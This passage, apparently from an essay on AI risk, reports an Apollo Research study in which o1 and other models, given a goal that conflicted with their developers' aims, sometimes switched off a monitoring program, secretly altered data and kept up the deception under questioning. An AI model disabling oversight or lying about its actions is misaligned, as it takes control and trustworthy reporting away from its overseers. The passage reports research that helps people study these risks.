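That half looked even more doubtful by December 2024, when Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research tested o1 and other models for *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave each model a goal, then let it find documents showing that its developers wanted something else. In some runs o1 switched off a monitoring program or secretly altered data, and when the testers questioned it later, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers. The testers had built these situations to tempt the models, and o1 often behaved well in them, but it could do all three things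 that Kotenkov had thought were still out of reach.
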